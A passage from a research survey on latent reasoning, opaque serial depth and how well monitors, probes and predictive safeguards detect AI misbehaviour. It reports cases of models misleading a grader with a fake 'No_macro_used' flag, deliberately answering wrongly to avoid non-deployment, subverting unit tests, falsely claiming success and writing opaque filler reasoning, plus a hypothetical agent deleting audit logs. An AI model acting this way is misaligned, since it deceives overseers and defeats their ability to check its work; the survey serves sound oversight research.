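| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If an overseer could read the second hidden layer's output, the longest unreadable chain would be the first two rows, and the depth would fall to 6.

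Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is too hard, so researchers calculate the depth of one circuit that works and treat it as an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted every written token as readable and obtained bounds from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 11,662 for the largest. In a standard transformer, the depth rises with the number of layers and only very slowly with the length of the text. If Coconut's thoughts are unreadable, each one adds the depth of another full pass through the network, and a model that saves unreadable memories and loads them later has no upper bound.

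Complexity theorists widely believe that low-depth circuits of any reasonable width cannot solve some planning problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a model with limited depth would struggle to do much planning between one written token and the next. Greater depth removes that obstacle, but a model with more depth may not use it to plan.

The result also depends on which states count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a state, or whether training pushed the state to resemble human writing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the training test into a fixed rule. Its variant, NLS depth, counts a state as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meanings the model learned from material people can understand, such as text, code or images.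 The rule also requires that developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens, or modified the model to use the old tokens as a code for another type of data.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety group Redwood Research, give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width of the hidden state and *S* the length of the text in tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width adds only 240. A thousand Coconut steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, to almost five million, whereas Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000.

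Developers can calculate NLS depth before they train a model, which makes it suitable for public commitments. OpenAI has already described GPT-6 Astra by the depth of its computation. But NLS depth doesn't reflect most of what training does to the text, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish.

### DiffusionGemma's readable states

The depth of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is low or high depending on which of these standards one applies. The model is adapted from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, but it fills a canvas of 256 initially random tokens instead of writing from left to right. At each of up to 48 denoising steps, it predicts probabilities for every position, keeps the tokens it predicts with the most confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. The predictions usually settle after 12 to 16 steps. The model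 then adds the finished canvas to the text and starts another.

Each step also passes one vector per position to the next step. The vector is a blend of token embeddings, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

*s* = the sum over all tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) × *E*(*v*),

where *E*(*v*) is the embedding of token *v*. If the model gives "logs" a probability of 60% and "files" 40%, the vector is 0.6 × *E*(logs) + 0.4 × *E*(files). Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways. If these states between steps are unreadable, the bound is 608,016 for 48 steps, 28.6 times the 21,235 of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, only the computation within a step counts, and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. With the usual number of steps, the higher figure would be about a third as large.

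Engels and colleagues tested whether the states are readable by restricting what the vectors could carry. In one version, they kept the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position and gave all other tokens the same small value. In another, they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%. In both versions, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, so those tasks did not require anything else the vectors contained.

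The team then examined the remaining tokens, using 800 prompts from real users. They counted a token as explained if it matched or closely resembled a token at the same or a nearby position in the final text. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens were explained, even in the earliest steps. With the top-eight rule, many were not explained in the later steps, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are mostly noise. Engels and colleagues concede they cannot rule out hidden reasoning in that noise.

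These results are good evidence of variable transparency, with some reservations. The matching rule is generous, since a comma counts as a match if the final text has one anywhere within ten positions. The model also still receives exact probabilities, so 0.61 and 0.62 are different inputs even when the list of words is the same. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because ordinary text never contains blends of embeddings, and they expect interpreting such vectors to become less effective as models grow. The lower figure seems right for the current DiffusionGemma, at least on the tasks Engels and colleagues tested. The higher figure is a better guide to what the same design might do after heavy reinforcement learning, which Engels and colleagues think could make its latent states much more opaque.

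They also compared the two models' monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the evidence it sees. In some tests, they changed the model's input in a way that altered its behaviour, then had a monitor look for the change's influence in the model's text. In others, the monitor had to find a step that every correct solution must contain. The monitors did about equally well on both models, although DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder. But its texts spanned many canvases, which it writes in order, as any other language model writes its text, so the tests do not show how well a monitor would do on reasoning that fits inside one canvas. They also provide little evidence about catching misconduct, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one test of that.

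### Readable words in an unreadable order

Although the intermediate states are mostly words, Engels and colleagues had trouble reconstructing how the model used them. In one case, they asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At the third step, the canvas held two overlapping versions of the response. One had a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and the other had a one-digit answer, which shifted every later word by one position. At the fourth step, the leading answer was 9, which is the correct count if 400 is included. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the square roots further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8.

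In this run, the reasoning corrected the answer. But the finished text shows an answer followed by reasons, so someone who sees only that text may suspect that the model invented the reasons afterwards. In other runs, an early answer becomes fixed before the reasoning has settled. The finished text could look much the same in both cases, so a reader needs the intermediate steps to tell them apart.

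The finished text can also omit a step that the result depends on. Engels and colleagues gave DiffusionGemma a number sequence to continue, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. In successful runs, the model often wrote the number first, used it to calculate the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold".

An engineer can recover such steps by saving every intermediate canvas, but this makes the monitor's prompts much longer and more expensive. Connecting the steps is harder, because any of the 256 positions can influence any other at every step. Engels and colleagues traced their examples by hand with a viewer built for the task, and describing the model's methods automatically remains an open problem. They found parallel versions of a response only where the spacing was not yet settled, and no convincing case of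 two different lines of thought held at once. It is therefore still unclear whether DiffusionGemma searches among alternatives by holding them in parallel.

DiffusionGemma is the clearest measured case of a model with readable states but a less readable process. This would matter for an agent that wrote its plan and its forecast on the same canvas, because an overseer could not tell from the finished text whether the agent based the plan on the forecast or fixed the plan first and adjusted the forecast to fit.

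### Signs of search that do not require latent reasoning

Hao and colleagues found evidence that Coconut explores several paths in parallel by measuring, after each continuous thought vector, how much probability the model gave to each place it could reach in a logic puzzle. The probability increasingly concentrated on places that led to the target. This looks like breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away before anything two steps away.

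Aswal and colleagues repeated the measurement on GPT-2 with controls that the original work lacked. One control went through the same training stages as Coconut but received learned filler tokens in place of its own hidden states, so it had no feedback loop. It still produced the same pattern, with the probability on the right places rising at each step. Another control kept the loop but mixed up the training stages, and this probability fell at each step. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule more than from the loop.

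GPT-2 with no training on the puzzles did not show the search pattern. But when Aswal and colleagues inserted thought positions into its input, it attended to them a good deal. Attention to thoughts is therefore not evidence of latent reasoning either, since a model that never learned to use them also shows it.

The researchers also removed the thoughts altogether when the models ran. The table gives the accuracy of the GPT-2 versions.

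| Model | Path puzzles, with thoughts | Path puzzles, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut barely depends on its thoughts for the path puzzles, where they supposedly show a search. It does depend on them for arithmetic, but there the readouts are poor evidence of how the model works. CODI's developers decoded intermediate results from its thoughts and took this as a sign that the model uses its thoughts as scratch paper. But Aswal and colleagues found even more such results in the filler-token model, which was less accurate and depended less on its thoughts.

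A model that can answer without its thoughts may still use them when they are present, because it can have more than one way to reach an answer. Aswal and colleagues tested this by amplifying the directions in the thoughts to which the loss was most sensitive. On the path puzzles, strongly amplifying these directions changed far more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions equally. The thoughts can therefore influence the answer even when the model doesn't need them. These experiments remove the main evidence that Coconut searches, but they don't prove that it doesn't. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

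Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied models of up to eight billion parameters and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained a linear map from continuous thoughts to a model's hidden states at the end of written reasoning steps, which recovered those states well. They describe the thoughts as faithful encodings of the reasoning and the early ones as "causal hubs".

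Chang and colleagues' own interventions give weaker support for this description. Removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers. Keeping the first thought and removing the rest changed 8.7%, so the first one made up for little of the loss. When they transplanted the thoughts from one problem into another, 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. However, small edits that pushed a thought towards the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers, and related edits improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. An engineer can therefore use the thoughts to steer the model. Showing that they are faithful would also require a comparison like the filler-token control, but Chang and colleagues compared their map only with leaving the vectors unchanged.

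### A latent planner with its own decoder

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, introduce PLaT, which separates reasoning from writing. A planner starts from the question and produces a chain of latent vectors. A decoder with its own weights turns each vector into a segment of up to eight tokens, without seeing the question or the earlier segments. The two train together to reproduce worked solutions, but the decoded text never goes back into the planner. The planner works through mathematics problems, so the decoded text shows steps of a calculation, not forecasts of what an action will do.

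The planner's chain is the same every time, but the decoder samples its words, so one vector can yield different text each time it is decoded. Wang and colleagues decoded each vector ten times and got 4.6 different segments on average, of which 4.3 were compatible with the reference solution. An overseer who reads one of these segments therefore has little reason to treat it as the step the planner took.

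The variety of PLaT's answers helps when a system can check many of them. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, PLaT's first answer was right on 36.2% of problems, compared with 54.6% for CODI and 50.0% for written reasoning. PLaT got at least one of 128 answers right on 80.6% of problems, compared with 72.4% for CODI and 93.2% for written reasoning. A developer who can generate the extra tokens therefore has little reason to prefer PLaT to written reasoning on these problems.

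Wang and colleagues warn that fluent readouts may be wrong or may not describe the computation behind an answer, and that nobody has verified that PLaT is useful for auditing. An engineer could start to test whether a readout describes the computation by changing one vector until its decoded step changes, then letting the planner continue. If the decoded step changes from "12 × 3 = 36" to "12 × 4 = 48" and the later steps still use 36, the readout did not describe what the planner was using.

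### Turning activations into sentences

SIM-CoT and PLaT both need worked solutions to train their decoders, which nobody has for a model's unspoken motives. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that does without such labels. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor *R* receives only that text and has to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

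‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

the squared distance between the original and reconstructed vectors. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. They first trained both copies on text summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

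Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, as if the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language.

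In the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers examined a training task that forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". According to the explanations, this was a way to mislead a grader, a motive that did not appear in the model's written output. A forecast of the program's behaviour would not have revealed it either.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports a controlled test in which an AI auditor, without access to the training data, had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders' explanations and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

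The explanations also contain false statements. When the Opus 4.6 autoencoder processed a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. This false detail can still help reconstruction, because it points the reconstructor towards Korean history, which the activation probably does represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

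An important error in an explanation may hardly affect the score. Suppose that an agent's activation represents whether the audit logs will survive, that both outcomes are equally common in the training data, and that the difference between them accounts for 0.1% of the variance. If the reconstructor gets everything else right, an explanation that doesn't mention whether the logs survive lowers the score by 0.001. An explanation that states the wrong outcome doubles the distance from the true value and so quadruples the squared error, lowering the score by 0.004. Scores between 0.6 and 0.8 leave ample room for such mistakes. The explanations could also carry information in their wording instead of their meaning, although paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

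Researchers can get better evidence for a claim in an explanation by editing the claim and checking whether the model's behavior changes. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This supports the claim that the reward influenced its choice, but researchers would have to repeat such a test for each claim that matters. Producing the explanations also takes a lot of compute, since the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run the verbalizer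 on every token of a long transcript.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by passing each of a latent reasoner's thoughts through an autoencoder that turns it into text and back, so every step leaves a readable record. Sheffield and colleagues consider this design and still count its depth as high. Training would favor sentences that encode the information needed for the next step, whether or not they kept their ordinary meaning. If the reconstruction were perfect, the model would compute the same thing as it would without the sentences.

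## Controlled comparisons of monitors that see reasoning, actions or activations

A developer who can't get a trustworthy readout of an agent's latent reasoning can still monitor its actions. To find out how much harder detection is without the reasoning, researchers have given monitors the same runs with and without it, and have trained probes on the agent's activations. These studies measure outcome-level transparency only indirectly, because an action monitor sees what the agent did, not what it predicted. The agent's forecast might include a delayed effect that its actions don't reveal, or omit something obvious from them.

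### Tests with a known answer

Scoring a monitor requires knowing what it should have found, which is hard to establish when the question is why a model did something. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) uses three kinds of test to get around this problem. According to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the work includes 13 evaluations across 24 environments.

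In an intervention test, the researchers change one thing in the model's prompt and check whether its behaviour changes. If the behaviour changes, the monitor should find signs of that influence. One change warns the model that nobody will deploy it if it has advanced cybersecurity knowledge. In one run, the model reasoned, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it," after receiving this warning.

A process test uses a problem that people know only a few ways to solve. For example, a physicist would use the Lorentz factor or one of two alternatives to work out a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of these steps in what the model wrote.

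An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor detects something that researchers can establish from the result alone. For example, a model that passes every unit test on an impossible coding task must have subverted the tests, and the monitor should detect this.

Guan and colleagues showed a monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, the actions only (tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer), the chain of thought only, or everything. They regard the action-only results as a guide to how well monitoring would still work if models stopped reasoning in text.

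### Working out a score

The score is the true positive rate, the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by the true negative rate, the share of good runs that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the bad runs and 10 of the good ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Flagging runs by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0.

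This score doesn't depend on how often the model cheats, so it suits comparisons between models. An overseer still has to consider that frequency. With both rates at 99%, the score is 0.98, but if the model cheats in only one run in 100, half of the monitor's alarms are false.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks a certain option in 25% of runs without a hint and 85% with one. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers. If a monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85. Suppose it also correctly stays silent in 90% of the runs where the model saw the hint but chose another option, and in 99% of the runs without a hint. Its score is then

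0.85 × √(0.90 × 0.99) = 0.80.

The adjustment is lenient. In the same example, the model actually followed the hint in 94% of the hinted answers, but a monitor needs to flag only 71% of them for a perfect true positive rate. It could therefore miss about a quarter of the answers that followed the hint without losing any score.

Noise also distorted the early results. Guan and colleagues originally kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to raise the rate of the behaviour, but about half of the problems with no real effect pass that filter by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a fix in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which accompanied their later code release. It is similar to using a second world model to counter the optimizer's curse. They run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, use 18 runs of each to decide whether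 to keep the problem, and compute the score from the other 12 of each. On a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability had seemed to fall late in one training run, but under the new rule too few problems remained at that stage to report a score.

### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

Guan and colleagues found that monitors restricted to actions did only moderately well. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better, even though they saw neither the tool calls nor the final answer, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that access to reasoning gives monitors the same advantage on a newer model. The size of the gap varies by model. Of the models Guan and colleagues compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to monitor from its chain of thought but relatively easy to monitor from its actions.

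To check their tests, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for writing reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model's score on the tests dropped sharply, mainly because it wrote much less reasoning. Later in training, the score kept falling while the length of the reasoning held steady, and some of the reasoning consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel".

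Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, compared the same three kinds of monitor on much smaller models. They added text to each question and tested whether the monitors could tell that the model had used it. In three tasks the text was relevant information, such as a new piece of evidence in a legal case, and in the other five it was the correct answer, which the prompt presented as the user's guess. The table gives the scores for each task, in percent, for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters.

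| What the model used | Final answer only | Chain of thought only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added legal evidence | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Added reference fact | 80.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| User's stated preference | 83.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| User's guess, engineering | 14.3 | 55.8 | 61.0 |
| User's guess, science | 5.0 | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| User's guess, health | 4.2 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| User's guess, safety | 4.1 | 28.5 | 31.7 |
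| User's guess, logic | 1.1 | 73.2 | 83.4 |
| Average | 35.9 | 72.2 | 74.7 |

These scores use only the adjusted true positive rate, so a monitor that flagged every run would get 100%. They are useful for comparing what the same monitor finds in different evidence, but they can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, which also account for false alarms.

Hiding the reasoning halves the score on average. The score falls only from 99.8% to 86.2% for added information, but from 59.6% to 5.7% for guesses.

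More evidence doesn't always help. For another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, the monitor averaged 81.4% when it read only the chain of thought and 75.2% when it read everything. Guan and colleagues also found a few cases in their own training runs where text in a model's final response misled the monitor, apparently because the model had written it to get a high score from a reward model. An overseer would also read a forecast before judging, so adding one could conceivably make detection worse.

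Wang and colleagues also varied how many times the Ouro models run their layers. When the smaller Ouro model was told to hide the user's guess, its chain-of-thought score on logic puzzles was 77.9% with four passes and 41.8% with eight. The score also fell in science and engineering, but it changed little or rose on the other five tasks. Nanbeige, which runs its layers twice, was no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size. Looping can therefore make written reasoning less informative, though still of some use to a monitor.

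### Reliance on a hint, with written and latent reasoning

Hiding a model's chain of thought from a monitor only approximates latent reasoning, since the model still wrote the text and may have answered differently because of it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares written and latent reasoning directly, using versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that answer immediately, reason in writing, or reason in latent space by the CODI or SIM-CoT method. Each version answered school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

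The researchers added a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

The hint was always correct because, if a model repeated a wrong hint, the answer alone would show that it had used the hint. On their own, the latent models would seldom give a randomly chosen wrong answer, less than 1% of the time in mathematics and less than 10% on the everyday questions. A correct answer could come from either the hint or the model's own work.

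Ferreira and colleagues measured monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The text monitor in the table is a language model they trained to recognize reliance from the question, the hint and the monitored model's output. The probe reads the monitored model's activations at the answer tokens.

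| How the model reasons | Maths, answer only | Maths, with reasoning text | Maths, probe | Everyday, answer only | Everyday, with reasoning text | Everyday, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| In writing | – | 0.92 | 0.91 | – | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

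For the latent models, "reasoning text" means the words the logit lens decodes from their latent states. In mathematics, losing the written reasoning lowers the text monitor's result from 0.92 to 0.81, and the logit lens recovers most of the difference. On everyday questions, neither the written reasoning nor the words from the logit lens help. The probe is the most consistent monitor across the two subjects, although for SIM-CoT on everyday questions it does no better than reading the answer.

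A monitor can reach 0.87 from a bare answer because it also sees the question, and has probably learned which questions the model can't solve without help.

The written reasoning in mathematics consists only of equations, so it can't mention the hint. Reliance on the hint shows up as a contradiction, as when the model computes 80 and then answers 60. Ferreira and colleagues found that the answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. For everyday questions, they looked for answers that the reasoning never mentioned, and found them in 26% of cases of reliance and 7% of other cases. A model can usually write a plausible reason for whatever option the user suggested.

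To test this explanation, they took the cases of reliance among the everyday questions and replaced the reasoning with reasoning from other questions. The text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The gain therefore comes from being able to compare the reasoning with the outcome, as an overseer might compare an agent's reasoning about audit logs with a forecast that omits the logs.

SIM-CoT's own decoder helped little in mathematics, where giving its output to the text monitor raised the result only from 0.81 to 0.83. On everyday questions, the decoder wrote nearly the same sentence whatever the question was. For example, when the model correctly answered where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the decoder wrote that people tend to go to a vacation in a house, though a reader can at least see that this is wrong.

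The probes' good results depend on having labelled examples of the behaviour from similar questions. On a second set of everyday questions, the probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53, almost chance, for SIM-CoT. In mathematics, the probes barely lost accuracy on new problems.

A model with one billion parameters is also very different from a planning agent. The published CODI model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when it received correct hints, so Ferreira and colleagues trained the models further until they exploited the hints. As in the game studies, that training didn't reward a model for hiding what the probe was meant to detect.

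### Properties that show in the outcome and properties that show in the reasons

These results make more sense after sorting the monitored properties by where an overseer could see them.

| Property | What the actions or answer show | What the reasoning can add |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves a mark on the outcome** | | |
| Cheating on an impossible coding task | Tests pass that no honest solution could pass | Whether the model meant to cheat |
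| Claiming success after every tool failed | Failed calls, followed by a false report | Sometimes nothing, because the lie takes no planning |
| Following a wrong hint | An unlikely wrong answer that matches the hint | How the hint influenced the model |
| **Shows mainly in the reasons** | | |
| Adopting a user's correct guess | The answer that honest work would give | Mention of the guess, or steps that don't lead to the answer |
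| Failing a test on purpose | An ordinary wrong answer | The decision to fail |
| Using a person's gender in a recommendation | A recommendation that looks normal by itself | Mention of the person's gender |
| Using a particular theorem | The correct number | The theorem |

The added information in the tests by Wang and colleagues is a borderline case. Monitors could usually detect its use from the final answer, but mostly because the answer included an explanation. The smaller Ouro model sometimes dropped the explanation when it ran more passes. In one example, its answer to a question about morning routines shrank from 156 tokens to six, leaving only the letter "A" in a box. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, the answer-only score for preferences fell from 46.2% to 2.6%, while the chain-of-thought score stayed at 100%. The evidence that the model had used the information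 was therefore in its explanation, which it could omit without changing its choice.

Seeing the reasoning doesn't guarantee detection either. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a model sides with the user when judging who was wrong in a personal dispute. A model also needs little reasoning when it only has to lie about having done a task, and Guan and colleagues found cases where the monitor missed such lies.

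An overseer can detect some properties only by comparing two outcomes. Researchers test whether a model relies on a hint by running it with and without the hint, and an overseer could do the same without reading any reasoning. For an agent that recommends investments, the overseer could change the client's gender and see whether the recommendation changes. The comparison takes extra runs, and the overseer has to guess which influence to remove. This method resembles the test of intention that rescores a plan as if another plan had the same side effect, but it needs access only to the agent's inputs and outputs.

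An influence can also appear in the reasoning without affecting the outcome. On the Memory test, which checks whether personal details stored about a user bias a model's advice, GPT-5.4 scored well below GPT-5. OpenAI inspected the monitor's apparent false alarms and found that in many of them the reasoning mentioned the stored detail and seemed to use it, but the grader judged the final advice unbiased. OpenAI suspects that this mismatch accounts for a substantial part of the drop, though it can't rule out that the model overstated its use of the detail. It has withdrawn the test from future system cards until it can improve the grading. Intervention tests in general miss such influences. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a paper on training models to be easier to monitor, counts an outcome as caused by an intervention only if it would not have occurred otherwise, and notes that this excludes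 any influence on the reasoning that leaves the outcome unchanged. An overseer might still want to know about such an influence, since it could change the outcome of a closer decision.

### Why the average is misleading

An average over tasks depends on how many tasks of each type the designers included. The action-only average for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking comes from three tasks with added information, which average 86.2%, and five with guesses, which average 5.7%:

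(3 × 86.2 + 5 × 5.7) / 8 = 35.9.

If there were five tasks of the first type and three of the second, the same model and monitor would average 56%. Neither figure would help an overseer decide whether to trust action monitoring for a particular danger. On the server, action monitoring might reveal that the audit logs were gone but not why the agent deleted them.

Averages can obscure changes over time in the same way. For the smaller Ouro model, the action-only average fell from 33.0% to 16.9% between four and eight passes. Almost all of the drop came from the tasks with added information, because the scores for guesses were already too low to fall much. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the tests that OpenAI released, groups its intervention results by the property monitored, which seems the better practice.

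### An experiment with forecasts

None of these studies gave a monitor a forecast, so they can't establish whether a decoded forecast would have made up for the missing reasoning. The gap between action-only and chain-of-thought monitors is also an imperfect measure of process-level transparency, because a chain of thought may contain predictions as well as reasons. For example, "this will make the tests pass without fixing the bug" is both a prediction and a reason. Most of the tasks are also questions with an answer rather than plans with side effects.

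The sorting above suggests that forecasts would help with side effects like the deletion of the audit logs, but very little with motives that don't change the outcome.

To test this, researchers would need an agent that writes its plan, forecast and reasoning separately, so that they can hide any of them from a monitor. They would build two sets of paired tasks. In the first set, both plans in a pair free 40% of the disk, but one also deletes the logs. In the second, both plans move the same backups to the same place, but in one case the agent does it to hide something from an auditor. The researchers could put that motive in the agent's instructions and hide those lines from the monitor, as Guan and colleagues did in a test of sabotage in OpenAI's code. The monitor would judge each plan before the agent carried it out, seeing different evidence each time.

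| Evidence shown with the plan | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Baseline |
| The agent's forecast | The main comparison |
| A forecast from an unrelated task | Checks whether any extra text changes the monitor's judgement |
| A correct forecast, from a trial run on a copy of the server | Separates errors in the forecast from failures to notice what it contains |
| The agent's reasoning, with predictions removed | Measures what the reasons add |
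| The agent's forecast and full reasoning | Upper reference point |

For each property, the share of lost detection that the forecast recovers is

(score with forecast − score with plan only) / (score with everything − score with plan only).

If the three scores for deleted logs were 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80, the forecast would recover half of the gap between 0.40 and 0.80. If a correct forecast recovered much more than the agent's own forecast, developers would know to work on the world model or the decoder. If even a correct forecast recovered little, they would know to improve the monitor.

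With a separate sample for each type of evidence, the experiment would need only about 290 bad plans per type to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true positive rate from 70% to 80%. Showing the same plans to every monitor would normally reduce that number. Repeating the experiment with plans that a latent planner has picked from 1,000 candidates would be harder, because the optimizer's curse makes the forecasts for those plans less trustworthy than the forecasts for plans that researchers wrote by hand.

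## Trials in which agents, safeguards and people are given predicted consequences

Researchers have run parts of such an experiment by giving forecasts to automatic safeguards, to agents, and to people who approve or reject an agent's actions. In most of these trials, a language model writes the forecast directly as text, without a decoder, so the trials mainly show what agents and people do with a forecast they can read.

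### How a predictive safeguard works

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, describe a safeguard for agents that operate a computer. One danger they want to prevent, similar to that of the disk-space agent, is that clearing out logs can look reasonable at the time but leave later auditors with nothing to trace. A safeguard that judges an action only by the current situation, which Chen and colleagues call reactive, has little basis for blocking such a clean-up.

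Before the agent starts, a language model turns an organization's safety documents into a list of rules. When the agent proposes an action, another language model acts as the world model. It receives the action, a text version of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and the rules. It writes one forecast of the immediate change on the screen and another of the action's effect on the whole task, such as an irreversible obstacle. It also lists the rules these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score *r*. If *r* is no higher than a threshold τ, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, it receives an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

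SafePred makes its long-term forecast from the current screen instead of simulating the later steps one at a time. Chen and colleagues distrust long rollouts because predicted states drift away from real ones and because an attacker can change the environment at any point.

SafePred was tested with GPT-4o as the agent on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from the WASP benchmark. The WASP tasks contain instructions planted by an attacker. OS-Harm also has tasks in which the agent may do something careless on its own, such as storing a password as plain text.

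| Safeguard | OS-Harm, kept to the rules | OS-Harm, task completed | WASP, kept to the rules | WASP, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is unusual for a safeguard, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from foresight. Chen and colleagues had the safeguards label individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, and SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. Forecasts barely helped SafePred recognize unsafe steps there, so much of its advantage on WASP may come from the advice it gives the agent afterwards. WASP is also a weak test of foresight, because Chen and colleagues class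 all of its risks as immediate.

Delayed risks appear in 44 of the OS-Harm tasks. Without a safeguard, the agent followed the rules in 41 of them, and SafePred prevented the violations in the other three. The general safety prompt also prevented all three, but with that prompt the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks.

### Optional and compulsory forecasts

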